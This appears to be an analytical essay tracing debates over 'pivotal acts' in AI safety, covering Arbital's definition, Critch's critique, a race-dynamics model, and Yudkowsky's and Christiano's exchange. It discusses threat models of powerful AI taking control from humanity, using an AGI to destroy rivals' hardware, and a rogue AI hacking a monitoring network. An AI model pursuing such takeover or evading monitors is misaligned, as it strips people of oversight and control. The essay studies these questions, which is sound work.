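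The edit also removed one of the three original tests, which counted an event as pivotal if it changed the conditions under which people win or lose. Under the new summary on Arbital, a pivotal event must decisively settle a win or drastically increase its probability. The example of the fifty uploaded researchers still relies on the removed test, because it is called pivotal on the grounds that it would "change the major determinants of winning". The uploads can still qualify under the new summary if they make a win much more likely.

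The revised page also changed the noun. It defines pivotal acts as "actions", but a few lines later says that researchers use the word for "good events". If an asteroid happened to destroy the only reckless AI project and greatly improved humanity's chances, that would be a good event, but nobody would have acted. Such cases are too rare to matter much. However, the word "act" makes people ask who would do it and with what right, and much of the criticism in 2022 was about those questions.

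### Critch's case against the intention

In April 2022, Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, attacked an argument that he had heard from dozens of people. It has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI later.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

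Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted the first two steps, except that he wanted the second to refer to what "the world allows". He rejected the conclusion because a group with an AGI does not have to shut down its rivals itself. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities before then, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. Those people could help regulate the technology.

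He also argued that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. A project that plans to attack its competitors needs staff who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its own members will start to suspect one another as the team grows. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Rival companies will hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety, and take more risks to build powerful AI first.

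Critch wanted humanity to develop tools for destroying dangerous hardware in emergencies, for example devices that disable electronics with a pulse of radiation, without a nuclear explosion. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build and use such tools.

None of this counts against Arbital's definition, since its list includes enhancing human intelligence and uploading researchers, neither of which requires an attack on anyone. The definition does leave out the harm done by planning an act, which is a real gap if the planning makes a race worse for years beforehand. MIRI's 2017 plan is more open to the criticism because it depended on a secretive project with a long lead, though MIRI allowed for a multinational collaboration. Critch's criticism applies most directly to how people were using the term in conversation. Some were joking about melting chip factories, but at least a dozen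 told him they were serious.

A commenter denied that these people were committing a fallacy, saying that they were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". This is a good reply to Critch's claim that the argument contains a simple mistake, but it doesn't answer his point about the harm done by the intention, a point the commenter accepted.

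Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical skill. Realistic plans fall between these extremes and need some of both. Critch welcomed this because it replaced an either-or choice with a range of possible plans.

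A third reader questioned the assumption that Critch shared with his opponents, arguing that a safe first AGI might protect people without stopping anyone. It might develop vaccines, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements, and its makers might stay ahead by earning more money. The reader later acknowledged that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the safe one.

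Yudkowsky had already conceded much of the political difficulty in November 2021. He did not expect the owners of any big AI laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. At best, he imagined, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. A reader pointed out that larger countries would be strongly tempted to seize the AGI from a country as small as Singapore. Yudkowsky thought the political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

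### A model of the race

The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* models Critch's worry as a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. The present situation is worth 0 to both, and a catastrophe is worth −1. A safe AI is worth u₁ to the developer who builds it first and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other. Each completed project has a probability p of causing a catastrophe.

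If the first safe AI lets its owner stop all other development, only one project ever runs to the end, even when both developers race. Racing then adds no danger once the other developer has started, and it gives the newcomer an equal chance of the larger prize. So it always pays to join. If nobody can stop the other project, both run to the end and the world faces the risk twice. It then pays to join only if

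(u₁ − u₂)/2 > p(1 + (u₁ + u₂)/2).

Suppose p is 50%, u₁ is 0.8 and u₂ is 0.4. These are invented numbers.

| | Value of staying out while the other races | Value of racing too | Chance of catastrophe if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first safe AI stops the other project | −0.3 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Both projects run to the end | −0.3 | −0.6 | 75% |

Racing alone is worth −0.1, so both developers would prefer that neither starts. When neither can stop the other, each developer should stay out whatever the other does. But if the winner can stop the loser, each should still join if it believes the other has begun, so even a suspicion could start the race.

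The model supports Critch's position when people still have a chance to prevent a race. But if both developers will race anyway, the pivotal act lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, which is Yudkowsky's reason for wanting one. The figures leave out the danger of the shutdown itself and any precautions the developers skip in their hurry, and including these would strengthen Critch's case.

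### Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists

In June 2022, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) used "pivotal act" more narrowly than the Arbital page does. It described a pivotal act as a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Somebody would have to carry out the pivotal act before then, using an AGI powerful enough to do it. Human enhancement would fit this description badly, since it doesn't stop anyone from building an AGI. The habit of treating "pivotal act" as another name for a shutdown therefore came partly from Yudkowsky himself.

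He denied that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He argued that people cannot stop all AGI development today because they face opponents about as capable as they are. An AI that changed this would have to do something people could not work out for themselves. Such a system would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone, so its makers would have to keep it safe by design, as engineers do with the core of a nuclear reactor. A weaker AI might improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter, but this would not stop a careless laboratory six months later.

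An AI that exceeds human ability is not always dangerous. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than people do and isn't dangerous, but it also can't stop a rival project, so it is not a counterexample to the whole claim. Yudkowsky's best evidence was that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. That is a reason to doubt that one exists, but it is not proof, particularly for acts that combine AI with political support.

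A pivotal act also has to work with little practice. Developers can train an AI on millions of cheap, harmless attempts at a small task, but they cannot fail a thousand times at burning the world's AI chips, because other people would notice. Yudkowsky would have accepted an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Many actors instead of one

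Critch agreed that no weak act exists but drew the opposite conclusion, that if it is unsafe for a single actor to change the world's course, many actors should do it together. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but Critch called it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. He thought a process was safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

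Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan seemed milder only because it was vague.

Other commenters pointed out more missing details. One doubted that anybody could build such a pulse device without a chemical warhead. The network would then be a set of missiles, and a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia would mean firing one into that country. The same commenter thought people could build computers that are effectively impossible to hack, using fixed programs, few inputs, and several machines that check one another. Another replied that a system able to recognise rogue AIs would need complex software and frequent updates, so a superhuman hacker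 could probably get into it.

These are strong objections to the immune system as Critch described it. Yudkowsky's questions show that even if many actors agreed, they would still need force against those who refuse. But a shared process could still be less dangerous than a single act, because participants in a gradual process can stop when part of it fails, and a country that distrusts the plan can insist on changes before it joins.

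The disagreement has little to do with the 2021 definition, which refers to "actions" and doesn't limit how many people may carry them out. One defender of the term welcomed Critch's idea of pivotal processes and objected only to making "pivotal act" taboo. The defender worried that researchers already made their views sound more normal than they were, and that a taboo would make candid discussion even rarer.

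### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2022) replied to *AGI Ruin* in the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AIs might well take control from humanity for good, and that a ban on building them would be a difficult policy problem. But he called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risk, and using up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned AIs had already repaired most insecure computers, a hostile one would have fewer to take over. Together these contributions could greatly reduce the risk, though no single one would be pivotal.

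This objection applies to the policy of searching for pivotal acts, which Yudkowsky recommended on Arbital, and to the part of MIRI's plan that relied on a task AGI, but not to the definition of a pivotal act.

Christiano also argued that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence and respond much more effectively than Yudkowsky expected. MIRI might answer that it wanted an AI with only the abilities its task required. But Yudkowsky had admitted in 2021 that machines able to find and melt every AI chip could probably learn to melt other things without much more work. Limiting the AI's task therefore does not limit its owners' power very much. This is the most serious objection to MIRI's plan. It also applies to the popular sense of the term, but not to human enhancement,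 at least not directly.

A political agreement to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thought its chances were much better than the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity. For example, if someone gives humanity a 2% chance overall and an agreement a 5% chance of working, the figures contradict each other, because the total should include the agreement. Anyone so pessimistic about AI needs to be extremely confident that politics will fail too, and Christiano did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence.

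They also disagreed about whether people could check an AI's proposals. Christiano pointed out that in nearly every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to find one. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* defended this view by arguing that engineers might need months or years to confirm that the chip-melting machines would attack only chips, and not people or the AI's off-switch. Christiano's rule is more convincing for research, which people can test in stages, than for machines that somebody has to release worldwide at once.

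Finally, Christiano doubted that one laboratory would be so far ahead. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so before any AI could design nanotechnology, earlier systems would have done something slightly less impressive. By then AI would already have transformed research, or killed people in "more boring ways". If he is right, the first group with an AI capable of a pivotal act will face many others with nearly equal AIs, which will make the act much harder to carry out.

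The evidence from the next four years favours Christiano somewhat. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* describes AI models that developers already use heavily in their own research, and whose abilities have grown gradually. Its critics answered that the sharp change may come later, once AIs can work for long periods without human correction. One critic thought Christiano had made better predictions than Yudkowsky, but not by a huge margin. The same critic reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a "slow" takeoff, meaning a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

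### Whether a pivotal act has to buy time

Raemon complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. People on LessWrong later argued about whether an act that gains little time can be pivotal. The title of one post said that a pivotal act AI might not gain much time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act which doesn't gain ample time is not pivotal, and cited the Arbital page. Martin Randall answered with the page's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, and Wentworth marked his agreement with the answer.

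Randall was right. Buying ample time is one way for an act to be pivotal, but the definition does not require it. The upload example is not the best proof, because uploaded researchers gain a great deal of subjective time, and someone could argue that this is another way of buying time. Human enhancement is a clearer case, because people who become much smarter get no extra time. An autonomous AGI with fully aligned values would secure a win at once, leaving nothing to buy time for.

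The post's author then described an act that many people would call pivotal even though a deadline follows it. In this story, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently closes every competing project. For other reasons, people must soon launch an autonomous AI, and they have very little time to choose its goals. One of the proposed goals has a flaw that nobody has noticed and would lead humanity to die out peacefully over a few dozen generations. Without the shutdown, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone, so the shutdown greatly improves humanity's odds.

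The author also changed the post's title, for a reason that depends on the 2021 edit. In the original post, the shutdown might have led to a future worse than extinction. Such an event would have been pivotal under the old definition, whether it turned out well or badly. Under the new definition, people can't call it a pivotal act until they know its effect is good. This makes the term awkward for judging plans in advance, which is probably why the revised list is headed "Potential pivotal acts".

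### Later usage and MIRI's call for a halt

After the edit, "pivotal" referred only to good events, but readers still added their own conditions. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, a page of answers to common questions about AI safety, explains the term through tasks for a well-aligned AI and presents Critch's post as a criticism of "unilateral" acts. Mayer (2023) wrote *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* for people who had not read the Arbital page, some of whom equated a pivotal act with taking over the world. In another discussion, one participant called all pivotal acts unilateral because it was hard to imagine agreement even within the US government. Another said that if the whole world agreed on a pivotal act, it would be "just regulation".

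Regulation can be a pivotal act under Arbital's definition if its effects are large and lasting enough. This matters for MIRI's position because the institute now campaigns for an international halt. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for governments to track AI chips and prevent very large training runs, and in 2025 he and Soares argued for a worldwide ban in a book. A comment on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* refers to MIRI's "Pause/Stop advocacy" and its hopes for a treaty.

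According to the same comment, prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell already agree with MIRI that the risk is real, but it is harder to convince experts that an indefinite global halt is better than trying as hard as possible to align AI. The commenter thought MIRI needed to win more technical arguments to convince them, and that the alignment researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes were arguing the details better than MIRI was.

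The entry on Yudkowsky's original list closest to a treaty is the borderline case of a world government that monitors dangerous technologies. A treaty would need much of the same monitoring without a single government, so it might be easier to agree on but also easier to leave. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if the major powers merely hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. A treaty that limited chips but left people free to improve their algorithms would not meet that condition.
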